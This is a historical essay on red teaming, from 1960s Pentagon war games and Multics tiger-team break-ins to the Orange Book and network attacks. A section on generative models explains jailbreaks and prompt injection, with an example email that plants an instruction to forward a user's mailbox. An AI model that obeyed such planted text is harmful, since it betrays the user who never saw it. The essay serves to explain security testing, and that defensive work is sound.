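# The history of red teaming in security, from 1960s war games to generative AI

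## What red teaming is and where it came from

Red teaming is the practice of having people act as an adversary against a plan, organisation or computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. Armed forces did this first, in war games. Computer security specialists then adopted the practice, and developers of artificial intelligence adopted it from them.

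One such war game, Sigma II-64, took place in the Pentagon in September 1964. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to know whether bombing North Vietnam would stop its support for the insurgency in the South. A Blue team played the American government, and a Red team played North Vietnam and its allies. Blue bombed heavily, and on the first day of play the umpires credited its aircraft with destroying every North Vietnamese target on the game's initial list. Red kept sending soldiers south anyway, while avoiding direct battle with American forces, working to undermine the South Vietnamese government and publicising the horror of the raids. By the last day, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and a bombing campaign against targets in China, and its members were arguing among themselves about nuclear weapons.

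In the game, a group of able people had the job of beating the plan, whereas a staff officer checking it would have counted aircraft and looked for errors.

### The basic terms

A red team is a group that has permission to act as an adversary against a plan, organisation or system, and reports what it finds. The defenders are called the blue team. Many exercises also have a white team, which the University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines as the coordinators or facilitators. In the Pentagon games, the umpires, called Control, filled that role.

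Three more terms come from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules, such as a flaw in a bank's website that shows one customer another customer's account. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. A bored student with a laptop, a dismissed employee who still has a password, and a foreign intelligence service require three different threat models, and a system may be safe against the student but vulnerable to the intelligence service. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system and list its weaknesses.

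A red-team exercise is usually broader than a penetration test. The team gets a goal, such as reading the finance director's mail, and picks its own route, which may include deceiving staff or walking into the building. Often nobody warns the defenders, so the exercise also shows whether they notice an intruder and how they respond. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) quotes the US standards body NIST, which asks for exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems".

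A red team starts from something the system should prevent, whereas an ordinary tester works through a list of things it should do. The system's owner cannot list the red team's checks in advance, because the useful finding is the one the owner did not think of.

Some writers use the term more broadly. The Council on Foreign Relations (2015), announcing Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, called the practice the work of "professional skeptics and saboteurs", which includes people who only critique a plan on paper. In computer security, the history of red teaming is mostly about people who attack systems.

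### From Kriegsspiel to the Sigma games

The Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel ("war game") in the early nineteenth century. Majumdar and colleagues give the year as 1812 and describe a tabletop game by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The US military had adopted war gaming by 1884, according to the historical introduction to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion of the Sigma games.

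Those games dealt with tactics, and elaborate rule books determined their outcomes. A looser kind appeared in the 1950s and was still taking shape when Bloomfield (1959) described it to the US Army War College in *Political Gaming*. Players acted as governments in a crisis, and umpires ruled on whether their moves were plausible. Bloomfield credited the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, with pioneering the realistic version. RAND had tried giving political factors numerical values but dropped the idea because the numbers oversimplified the world.

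Two of Bloomfield's remarks apply to every later red team. He doubted that Americans, however well they acted, would react as people from a very different culture would. He also pointed out that designers can have a team either copy the probable behaviour of a known government or follow a "deviant strategy" and play as well as it can. Copying tests the plan against the enemy the planners expect, while playing freely is less realistic but may reveal a weakness which that enemy would miss.

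The Pentagon ran ten Sigma games between 1962 and 1967. Each began with a written scenario, and the teams responded as their governments would, in messages that set out their military and political actions. A control team then judged the moves, rewrote the situation and asked for another round. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that a single game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run.

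Sigma I-62, played in February 1962, started with a crisis in Laos and spread to Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Maxwell Taylor umpired. Red played the whole communist side, at times with separate cells for China, the Soviet Union, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the southern insurgents. Schneider and Ganz quote the Red team without naming its members. "Our objective was to win even though it might take years," Red said afterwards, while Blue seemed to want only not to lose. The game's lesson about American troops was that, once in, "they will be there for some time".

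More names survive for Sigma II-64, though censors removed most of them from the record. Ray Cline, a deputy director of the CIA, played for Red with attention to China's aims. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, and General Harold K. Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, was also on the team. Accounts differ about others. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel that she thought John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, had played Red in both of the 1964 games, while another list of players puts him on Blue in September. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, wrote that General Earle Wheeler led the North Vietnamese side as Army chief of staff. By September Wheeler had left that post to chair the Joint Chiefs, so Kempster either named the wrong man or confused the year's two games.

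### What became of the conclusions

Schneider and Ganz write that in game after game, Blue tried to bomb the North into submission and ended up in a long and costly war. The war that followed went much the same way, and later writers have called the games prophetic, though some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Harold Ford writes in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the CIA's own history of the period, that the officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar, ten days before President Lyndon Johnson did. But play opened on 12 April in that calendar, which suggests that the game's staff had written the landing into the backdrop. H. R. McMaster, a general and historian of the war, wrote in a passage reprinted in the 2009 blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* that the game ended after five years of fighting with 500,000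 American troops committed. That is hard to reconcile with the Hoover account, in which a game usually covered two to four months.

The main finding, that bombing would not break the North, has better support, but it too came from people's judgement, since Control decided how much punishment North Vietnam could absorb. Several Red players had commissioned, or heard the results of, a RAND study based on about 145 interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, which described a highly motivated enemy. Schneider thinks the study shaped both Red's play and Control's rulings. That made Red a better imitation of the enemy, but it also means that the enemy's toughness was partly an assumption of the game. The historian Mark Moyar also argued at the Hoover panel that Sigma mostly examined gradually increasing pressure, so it gave little evidence about the sudden heavy blow that the Joint Chiefs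 favoured.

A few officials took the result seriously. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, asked his superior in 1964 why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Robert J. Myers, who played for the CIA, wrote that there was "a grave question of how the US is supposed to win". Schneider and Ganz say the games swayed John McCone, the CIA's director, but a former aide recalls in the CIA history that McCone "hated all war games" and attended only one session of Sigma II.

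The more powerful players objected. Bundy found the conclusion "too harsh". General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force thought the game gave air power too little weight, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought it put emotion above rational calculation of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. Robert H. Johnson, a former State Department official, told Kempster that the president had probably read them, but this is weak evidence, and in any case systematic bombing began within months. The 1965 game had even less chance to influence policy. It ran from 26 July to 5 August, and the president announced his decision to send more troops on 28 July, while the teams were still playing. The organisers had planned a briefing of several hours for senior officials but got thirty minutes.

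Schneider suspects that the games had a different use, which was to keep the Joint Chiefs occupied until after the November 1964 election. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior diplomat, later described that spring's planning as an "emotional safety valve". *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* makes probably the fairest criticism, that officials were right to distrust a game as a forecast but should have examined their own assumptions. Officials who disliked a Sigma result could blame the umpires. Tiger teams, experts hired to break into computers, began work a few years later, and their results left no room for that excuse because a break-in either succeeds or fails.

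### Where the name comes from

The use of red and blue for opposing sides is older than RAND, the Pentagon and McNamara's review of an aircraft contract, which various popular accounts credit as the source of the term "red team". A 2017 NDU Press review of Zenko's book traced the term to military maps that show friendly forces in blue and the enemy in red, and the Prussian war-game pieces fit that explanation.

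Writers usually say that RAND's Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Majumdar and colleagues repeat this, and an earlier version of their text, *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise* by Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, supports it with a footnote that leads to Wikipedia. Bloomfield, a much better source writing in 1959, supports RAND's claim to the technique but not to the name, since he refers to "American, Soviet, and Eastern European teams". The colours appear very soon afterwards in Polex II, a political exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from around 1960, whose organisers called the sides Red (Soviet) and Blue (US). A Hoover catalogue entry describes a game about Berlin that RAND ran in September 1961, with papers for a Red Team and a Blue Team, but the entry may be unreliable because its title, *SIGMA I-62 Final Report*,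 belongs to another game.

The Pentagon's use of "Red" and "Blue" is better documented, because the players and the director of the 1962 Sigma game used the terms in comments they wrote at the time.

The McNamara story concerns the TFX, a fighter aircraft for which Boeing and General Dynamics competed. McNamara supposedly had a red team and a blue team argue over which company should win. The contest itself is well documented. Military evaluators preferred Boeing in all four rounds, but McNamara chose General Dynamics in November 1962. The paperwork refers to an evaluation team, a Source Selection Board and an Air Council. We know the colours from later retellings, and a memo or press report from those years that used them would show that they date from the contest.

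Several institutions were calling teams Red and Blue by about 1962, and no single inventor is known. "Red" then meant the side that played the communists. "Red team" later came to mean a group that attacks its own employer's systems.

### Why "secure" is a negative property

Running a program and getting the right answer shows that it works, but a single test cannot show that it is secure. A program is secure only if no attacker in the threat model can break the security rules through any sequence of actions available to them. One successful attack disproves the claim that the program is secure, while a failed attack rules out only the sequence that was tried.

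There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. An input of only 100 bytes can take about 10^241 different values, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second for a century would get through roughly 3 × 10^18.

In other fields, engineers can leave many cases untested because they can use a sample to estimate how often a system fails. If a program fails on one ordinary input in a million, its owner may reasonably accept that. Sampling is much less useful for security, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. An attacker who finds the one bad input will use it to make the program fail every time.

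A system's owner has to say what must never happen before anyone can test for it. Majumdar and colleagues make this an early step for AI projects, whose planners should state what they "absolutely cannot allow" a system to do. There are then two ways to support a claim that the system won't do these things. One is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions, which can cover every case at once. The other is to have capable people attack the system and see whether they fail. The security writer Bruce Schneier regards this as the main evidence that anyone can have.

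### Generative models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A generative model is an AI system trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or actions. The kind that matters most here is the language model, which handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of single steps:

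P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor also depends on the user's request.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more. In the first stage of training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model's abilities in chemistry or French grammar are stored in these parameters, not in rules written by a programmer, and nobody can read the parameters line by line as an engineer reads a program.

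A model trained only in this way will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it is more likely to reply helpfully and tends to refuse harmful requests. Many also add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. All such measures are called safeguards. Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but does not reliably remove the knowledge behind them.

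A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Typically, the attacker rewords or disguises a request until it no longer resembles the ones the model learned to refuse. "This model will not give harmful help" is a negative property that must hold for anything a person can type.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The model receives both the request and the planted instruction as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its basic design guarantees that it will follow the first and treat the second only as content. Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, prompt injection makes the user the victim, who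 may never see the planted instruction.

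## Tiger teams against shared computers, 1967 to 1985

In the early decades of computing, organisations with secrets protected a computer mostly by locking its room, so a thief had to get into the building. Weissman (1969), in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, called this the "sheltered" approach and observed that it favoured machines that ran one job at a time. The staff could run a secret job, take away its tapes, wipe the memory and begin the next job.

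Time-sharing removed this protection. A time-sharing computer switches its processor between users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed an early one, CTSS, in 1961. Users sat at terminals, often in other buildings, and their programs and files shared the same memory and disks. Only the operating system, the program that controls all the others, kept one user's program away from another user's data. A locked door could not stop a legitimate user who found a mistake in the operating system.

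### Ware's session and report

Willis Ware of RAND chaired a session on the security of shared computers at a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) listed how each part of a typical shared computer could leak information. An operator could load a rigged version of the controlling software. A maintenance engineer could rewire the processor so that it seemed normal while its protections did nothing. Eavesdroppers could tap the lines to the terminals or pick up the machine's radio emissions. An ingenious user could learn the structure of the software well enough to alter it without the operators noticing.

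He had no break-ins to report, and asked his audience to assume that the threat existed "at least in principle if not in fact". He reasoned that how much an outsider would spend to get information, and how much its owner would spend to guard it, depended on what it was worth to each of them. At the same session Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, argued that engineers could probably build systems in which the cost of protection was proportional to the amount of protection the owner wanted.

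Ware was less hopeful that anyone could know whether a system was safe. A computer has so many internal states that some will never occur in its lifetime, and a large program has so many paths that an error may appear only once. Somebody would still have to certify the software. The armed forces had security officers who could become computer experts or rely on them. A business could only trust the manufacturer, and Ware asked how it would know that the manufacturer had not kept a secret way in. The makers of Multics, a new time-sharing system at MIT, were also cautious. *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967), another paper from the conference, refers to the difficulty of maintaining privacy in systems "still not fully comprehended".

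In October 1967 the Defense Department's research agency set up a task force chaired by Ware. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), was first classified Confidential, and RAND did not reissue it for the public until October 1979.

The task force distinguished closed environments, where every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal over protected lines, from open ones, where some users have no clearance and connect over ordinary lines. The members concluded that existing technology could make a closed system acceptably safe, but not an open one. They also thought that the danger rose with what a user could do. A clerk who can only choose among fixed queries poses little threat compared with a programmer who can write new software.

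The task force thought the most serious software risk was probably a loophole that the designers had not foreseen. An attacker could search for loopholes, while the defenders could neither test every combination of conditions nor reliably quantify the risk of a leak. The members wanted a secure system to test itself by regularly attempting forbidden operations. They could recommend only that a team of experts judge, case by case, whether a system was safe enough.

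### DIAOLS and other early break-ins

The Defense Intelligence Agency ran an intelligence system called DIAOLS on GECOS, a General Electric operating system, and wanted to let people with different clearances use it at the same time. After extensive testing of its own, the agency let in test teams from the rest of the intelligence community in July 1971. They finished in August 1972.

*B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by Van Vleck, one of the designers of Multics, quotes an account of the test: "For the DIA, the test was a disaster." The attackers had penetrated GECOS so thoroughly that they controlled it from a distant terminal. Officials proposed more tests, but DIAOLS never received approval to mix clearance levels. The account lists no individual flaws, so it is impossible to tell whether the agency's own testers had looked in the wrong places or had not tried to break in.

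The result mattered beyond one agency because the military's worldwide command network ran a special version of the same system. Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's computer business and shortened the system's name to GCOS, had won a $46 million order in October 1971 for 35 mainframes for the network. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports that attackers had by then broken into ordinary GCOS, the command network's version and IBM's OS/360, but it names the exercises without describing them. Karger and Schell complained that managers whose systems had been broken into rarely let anyone publish the details. They did describe one deliberate weakness of OS/360, a service program nicknamed SUPERZAP that bypassed the normal controls.

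People called the attackers tiger teams. In *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, a history of American military computer experts, Slayton writes that the teams of the late 1960s and early 1970s were "always successful". Because so many reports are restricted, outsiders cannot count the attempts or check how hard each one was. The best public evidence comes from the attack on Multics, because the attackers published their methods, the hours they worked and their program listings.

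### Why the Air Force attacked Multics

The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted one time-sharing machine for users at every level from unclassified to top secret. The usual alternatives were to buy a separate computer for each level, wipe one machine between jobs, or give every user the highest clearance. An Air Force panel estimated that these alternatives might cost the service an extra $100 million a year.

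Multics was the leading candidate. Its designers had made security a goal from the start in 1965, and Honeywell now sold it. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the Air Force proposed a research project to strengthen Multics, but Honeywell at first declined because it considered the system secure enough already. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, and Paul Karger, a lieutenant, set out to get evidence that it was not secure enough. Schell had earned his doctorate with work on Multics, and Karger had worked on it as an MIT undergraduate.

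They worked from March 1972 to June 1973 with support from MITRE, a non-profit research company. The effort took less than half of one person's time, so they aimed to find just one weakness each in hardware, software and procedures.

MIT and Honeywell's plant in Phoenix routinely sold computer time, and the Air Force bought some at each under contracts that allowed security testing. The attackers used no privileged accounts on either machine. They could read the source code, as could every user at MIT. Their main advantage was a second Multics at an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, where they had privileges and could rehearse an attack before trying it at MIT. A foreign intelligence service could have gained the same advantage by buying a machine.

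They tried to act as a real agent would, taking or changing sensitive data without alerting the staff, but they had a rule against doing real harm. They encrypted their attack programs when not using them, kept listings and recovered passwords in a safe approved for top secret papers, and delayed publication until the flaws they described had been repaired. They still crashed the machine at MIT twice in one day in October 1972, while other people were using it for their work. The first crash came from a typing mistake they made when they had to retype a program by hand.

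### Flaws in hardware, software and procedure

Multics divided memory into segments, each with a record of whether the current user could read it, write to it or run it. The processor was supposed to check that record at every use. To test this, the team wrote a program called the subverter, which attempted one forbidden or sensitive operation a minute for 1,100 hours spread over a year. No component failed, but the subverter found an arrangement of instructions for which the processor skipped the check. Honeywell said informally that engineers had introduced the error when modifying MIT's machine and had then copied the modification to every other site. Reviewing the original design could not have revealed the flaw, because that design was sound.

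Multics software ran in rings of privilege, with the core of the operating system, called the supervisor, in ring 0 and ordinary users further out. The team found three flaws in the barrier between them:

- **Argument checking.** A user's program that asks the supervisor for a service gives it the address of some data. The supervisor checked that the user had the right to change the data there, and then looked up the address a second time to do the work. An attacker could arrange for the address to lead to a permitted place during the check and to a forbidden one afterwards.
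- **A privileged routine in the user's ring.** Developers had moved one privileged routine out of ring 0 to make error handling faster. They thought this was safe because users could enter the routine only at its first instruction. But the routine relied on a value that the user could set, and an attacker could use that value to jump to privileged code elsewhere.
- **An unlocked register.** The supervisor had originally relied on a register, a small store inside the processor, that users could not change. Developers later unlocked it to help the designers of programming languages, and began to search the supervisor for code that still depended on the lock. They never finished. Karger and Schell guessed as much, looked for a place that the search had missed, and found one.

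An early attempt to use the misplaced routine crashed the system because the team was working from an out-of-date listing. The maintenance staff blamed the crash on a disk error.

These software flaws let the team defeat the procedural controls. Multics kept each user's identity in protected memory, where the user supposedly could not forge it. The attackers changed theirs to an administrator's, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They altered system files and reset the dates that would have revealed the change. They also copied the password file. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck remembers them handing him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting. He had written the code that scrambled the passwords, and they needed only a few hundred guesses to reverse it. Karger and Schell thought the password file was little use to an attacker,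 since anyone able to reach it could almost certainly read everything else.

Their estimates of the hours spent, which they considered generous because nobody had kept exact accounts, were as follows.

| Task | Finding it | Confirming it | Making it convenient to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware check bypass | 60 | 5 | 8 |
| Argument checking | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| Privileged routine | 0.5 | 2 | not attempted |
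| Unlocked register | 0.5 | 8 | 80 |
| Forged identity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Planted trap door | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Password file | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| Total | 73 | 38 | 146 |

The total was 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time, excluding the work of writing the subverter and unscrambling the passwords. Finding the three software flaws took two hours altogether. The paper estimates that the attack required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming on Multics. That put it within easy reach of an espionage service but not of just anyone, since few people in 1972 had that experience.

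### The trap door that Honeywell shipped

A trap door is hidden code that lets its author back in later, even if maintenance staff have repaired the flaw that first gave access. The team wanted to know whether a manufacturer's quality checks would catch one.

The team hid its first lasting trap door in a supervisor routine on the old Multics processor, the 645. It opened only for a caller with a secret 72-bit key. A tester guessing a billion keys a second would need around 150,000 years to try them all. The team had first chosen a different routine, but moved the trap door after learning that developers were about to recompile that routine, which would have erased the change. Honeywell removed the trap door after a briefing in the spring of 1973, before it could spread.

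The team put its next trap door into the development system at MIT for the 6180, the processor that replaced the 645. This version was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell copied the software to its customers, and the team confirmed that the trap door had reached the Pentagon's machine. Their June 1974 report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when General Motors noticed a routine returning an odd error code during an intensive security audit of its own Multics. Without that side effect, the trap door might have lasted much longer.

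Accounts conflict on whether anyone found the planted code. Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180 Multics. Karger and Schell say theirs was found, and their version is more convincing because they planted the code and cite a Multics site history that describes its discovery. They also say they left no trap doors behind, which is true only if the harmless one is excluded.

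The 1974 report also described a trap door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Such a compiler could insert a trap door whenever it compiled the operating system, and could insert the code for doing so into each new copy of itself. Recompiling everything from clean source code with that compiler would not remove the trap doors. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built a version of this and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, crediting an "unknown Air Force document".

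### The verdict on testing

Karger and Schell wrote that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". Their trap door is the best support for this. A team that didn't know its 72-bit key could have attacked the Pentagon's machine for months without guessing it, and that failure would have suggested that the machine was secure. In 2002, when Karger was working in an IBM group that was paid to break into systems, he and Schell still held that such testing finds some kinds of flaw but is useless against malicious code activated by a secret key.

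They still considered Multics much more secure than its competitors, and thought that with improvements it could serve a closed group of people with Secret and Top Secret clearances. The break-ins alone could not establish that Multics was more secure, because GCOS and OS/360 had also been broken into. They based the comparison on how Multics was built. Its security functions were in identifiable places, while those of the other systems were scattered throughout the supervisor.

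Honeywell was slower to accept the bad news. In September 1973 a Phoenix newspaper printed a company press release stating that the Air Force had found some problems in Multics, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system. In fact, some of the problems remained and the Air Force had not certified Multics. On 14 September the team made an illegal message quoting the press release appear on the operator's console of the new 6180 in Honeywell's Phoenix plant. The team took less than five hours to find, confirm and exploit the flaw they used, but Honeywell did not work out the cause until March 1974.

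### The reference monitor

The remedy came from the Air Force panel that had made the $100 million estimate. James P. Anderson, a security consultant, wrote up its conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). Schell had convened the panel and contributed the central idea, the reference monitor: a combination of hardware and software that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. Karger and Schell give three conditions that it must meet:

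1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs at every reference to data anywhere in the system.
3. It is small enough for someone to prove it correct.

They complained that the designers of GCOS and OS/360 had tried and failed to prevent tampering, had built in bypasses such as SUPERZAP, and had produced software too large and tangled for anyone to begin a proof. In Multics, the hardware check on each segment could provide the constant checking and the rings could keep users from tampering, but size was still an obstacle. According to Van Vleck, Ring 0 had about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, and trusted programs outside it had another 10,000. Much of this code was there for speed and had nothing to do with security.

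The size condition limits how much code anyone has to prove correct. The remaining code can reach data only through the monitor, so it cannot break the rules, however bad it is.

A proof still depends on its assumptions, and some would have been false for Multics. Even a correct proof about ring 0 would have assumed that the processor checked every reference, which it did not. A proof about source code would have missed a trap door inserted by the compiler. Proofs and attacks therefore find different mistakes, though Karger and Schell put more weight on proof.

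Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began to build a smaller core for Multics. Prototypes suggested that they could halve its size, but that the system would run noticeably slower. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to all its computer security work, and the new core never reached customers. Researchers later proved some smaller systems correct, but in the 1970s such proofs were still largely a goal, and anyone who had to judge the security of an existing system still had to attack it.

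### The flaw hypothesis method

Early tiger teams relied on their members' talent. Clark Weissman, who described the locked computer room in his paper on ADEPT-50 and sat on Anderson's panel, worked with colleagues at the System Development Corporation in California to turn break-ins into a procedure. His colleague Richard Linde described this procedure, called the flaw hypothesis method, in *Operating System Penetration* (1975). Karger and Schell had already followed similar steps. They postulated a weakness, verified it, rehearsed at Rome and then attacked the system at MIT.

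1. **Learn how the system controls access.** The team reads manuals, design papers and code to find out what the system protects, which parts do the protecting and what those parts take for granted. For Multics this meant understanding the segments, the rings and the calls between rings.
2. **List suspected flaws.** The members write down every weakness they can think of before testing any of them. They draw on flaws known from other systems, and on places where programmers made exceptions, changed their minds or joined separately written parts. The unfinished search for code that relied on a locked register was an obvious candidate. The team then ranks the list by how likely each flaw is and how much damage it would allow.
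3. **Confirm or reject each one.** Reading the code often settles the matter on paper. The team runs a live test only where doubt remains, because tests take time and can crash the machine.
4. **Generalise.** A confirmed flaw probably has relatives, since the same programmers made the same assumptions elsewhere. The team asks what kind of mistake it is and searches for others like it, which adds new suspicions to the list.

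Weissman's later account added a further step, in which the team recommends repairs.

Generalising from one flaw to others like it distinguishes the method from a search for a single way in. MIT researchers did something similar in 1973, when they searched the Multics supervisor for places where data could change between a check and its use, the mistake behind the argument-checking flaw. Van Vleck reports that they found many, at least eight of them exploitable. Fixing only the example in the Air Force report would have left the others in place.

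The method made the procedure repeatable, but two teams following it will still write different lists, and neither can know what is missing from its own. The method also has no natural stopping point, so a team stops when it runs out of time, money or ideas. A customer who reads that a team found nothing needs to know who was on it, what they could see and how long they worked.

### The Orange Book

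The government eventually tried to combine mathematical proof and attack testing in one standard. In August 1983, a new Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency, with Schell as deputy director, published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The Defense Department reissued it as a standard in December 1985. The center placed systems submitted by manufacturers in one of seven classes. Higher classes required more security features, tougher attack testing and more mathematical proof.

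| Class | What attack testing had to show | Specification and proof |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; this class was for systems that failed the rest | None |
| C1 | No obvious way around the protections | None |
| C2 | As C1, and no obvious flaw exposing other users' data, passwords or audit records | None |
| B1 | A team that knew the system had analysed its design and code and tried to break it; the maker had removed or neutralised the flaws found | A model of the security policy, formal or informal |
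| B2 | The system was "relatively resistant to penetration" | A formal model, proved consistent with its axioms, and a written description of the system's interface |
| B3 | The system was "resistant to penetration", with no design flaws and only a few correctable coding errors | As B2, with a convincing argument that the description matched the model |
| A1 | As B3, with the formal specification as a possible guide to attacks | A formal specification, checked against the model by formal and informal methods |

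Even A1, the highest class, did not require a mathematical proof of the program itself. The maker had to prove what it could about the specification and then show informally that the code matched it. An informal check could miss a coding error, which is one reason A1 still called for an attack.

The Orange Book's testing guidelines required evaluators to know the flaw hypothesis method or an equivalent. For the C classes, they had to devise at least five attacks of their own and spend at least 20 hours at the machine. The minimum rose to 15 attacks and 30 hours per person for the B classes, and to 25 attacks and 50 hours per person for A1. These requirements were modest for a certificate that might be used to choose which systems held government secrets. Karger and Schell had spent 257 hours on what they considered a very limited effort, though their figure included reading code as well as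 working at a terminal.

Multics received a B2 rating in 1985. According to Olin Sibert, a contributor to Van Vleck's history, people involved had tried to write the criteria so that Multics could pass, which made the rating partly circular. Evaluators still found gaps in its audit records, security tests and documentation. A B3 rating would have required the smaller core that the Air Force had stopped paying for. Honeywell cancelled Multics just after the evaluation ended, so the rating was of little use to future buyers.

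Other manufacturers had similar trouble with timing. The vague criteria took long sessions to interpret, and evaluations were slow and expensive, which discouraged even parts of the Defense Department from asking for high ratings. Slayton describes a more modest success at the lower ratings. In 1987 a government committee directed federal agencies to use only systems rated C2 or better for national security information by 1992, and this seems to have raised standards in the wider market. Steve Lipner, who had managed security research at MITRE in the 1970s, similarly judged that the Orange Book failed to produce many highly secure systems but did get ordinary manufacturers to include security controls.

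It was also designed for a buyer judging one computer. The Defense Department had about 500 microcomputers in 1980 and more than 36,000 in 1985. Most of them had no built-in security features, and the department was connecting more and more of its machines to one another. The center published a long series of interpretations to extend the criteria to new kinds of product, including networks. But a rating applied to a particular system in a particular configuration, and the staff who bought rated systems generally did not know how to build a secure network out of them.

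## Red teams attack live networks, 1984 to the 2020s

The Orange Book rated one computer at a time, but someone who wants an organisation's secrets can get them through any of its computers, a careless guard or a helpful clerk. In the 1980s, red teams began to attack whole organisations, including their buildings, their staff and the people whose job was to notice an intruder.

### Red Cell

In early 1984 Vice Admiral James Lyons, who thought the US Navy was complacent about terrorism, had Commander Richard Marcinko form a unit called Red Cell to stage mock attacks on naval bases. The unit worked mostly without computers. Marcinko had recently led SEAL Team Six, a commando unit, and 13 of Red Cell's 14 members came from it.

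In June 1985 the team attacked the submarine base at New London, Connecticut. Members took a small boat flying a Soviet flag close enough to photograph the dry docks, and later planted dummy explosives in a submarine's control room. That September they got onto the naval station at Point Mugu, California, and left a stolen weapons carrier loaded with dummy bombs next to the president's parked aircraft. Many of these details come from Marcinko's memoir *Rogue Warrior* (1993), and he had reason to make the raids sound impressive.

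In March 1986, during an exercise at the Seal Beach weapons station in California, Red Cell members seized Robert Sheridan, the base's civilian security chief, outside his home and held him for about 30 hours. His wife, who knew nothing of the exercise, pointed a pistol at the men until Sheridan talked her out of it. He later sued the government, saying that his captors had beaten him. The kidnapping may have exposed a real weakness, but hurting Sheridan would have taught the Navy nothing more about its base. Red teams now normally agree in writing beforehand on what they may do to people.

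### Breaking into one's own site

By the early 1990s an intruder could reach thousands of organisations over the internet. Dan Farmer had seen the resulting break-ins at CERT, an emergency response centre founded after a self-copying program disrupted the internet in November 1988. He then moved to the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which let him attack its machines. *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) records that he once spent a winter holiday breaking into the workstations of Sun's chief executive and 49 of its 50 vice-presidents, with permission, and that he thinks the last one had switched off his computer.

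In 1993 Farmer and Wietse Venema, a Dutch programmer, published *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, which told administrators to examine their networks as an intruder would. The paper showed how an outsider could start with no knowledge of a machine and end up running commands on it, often through services that were working as intended.

They were especially worried about trust between machines. Users could list other computers from which they could log in without a password. In an informal survey of about a dozen sites with some 40,000 accounts, nearly 10 percent of accounts had such a list, and every site directly on the internet trusted a user or machine at some other site. An administrator could therefore do everything right and still lose control because of a mistake elsewhere. Most of the administrators surveyed knew a lot about security, so typical sites were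 probably worse.

The paper also described an intruder's list of 656 target machines. An outsider could easily copy the password file from 24 of them. Farmer and Venema used a cheap workstation to run a free password-guessing program on the 1,594 entries in those files. The program found more than 50 passwords in ten minutes and 259 within a few days, including five that gave complete control of a machine.

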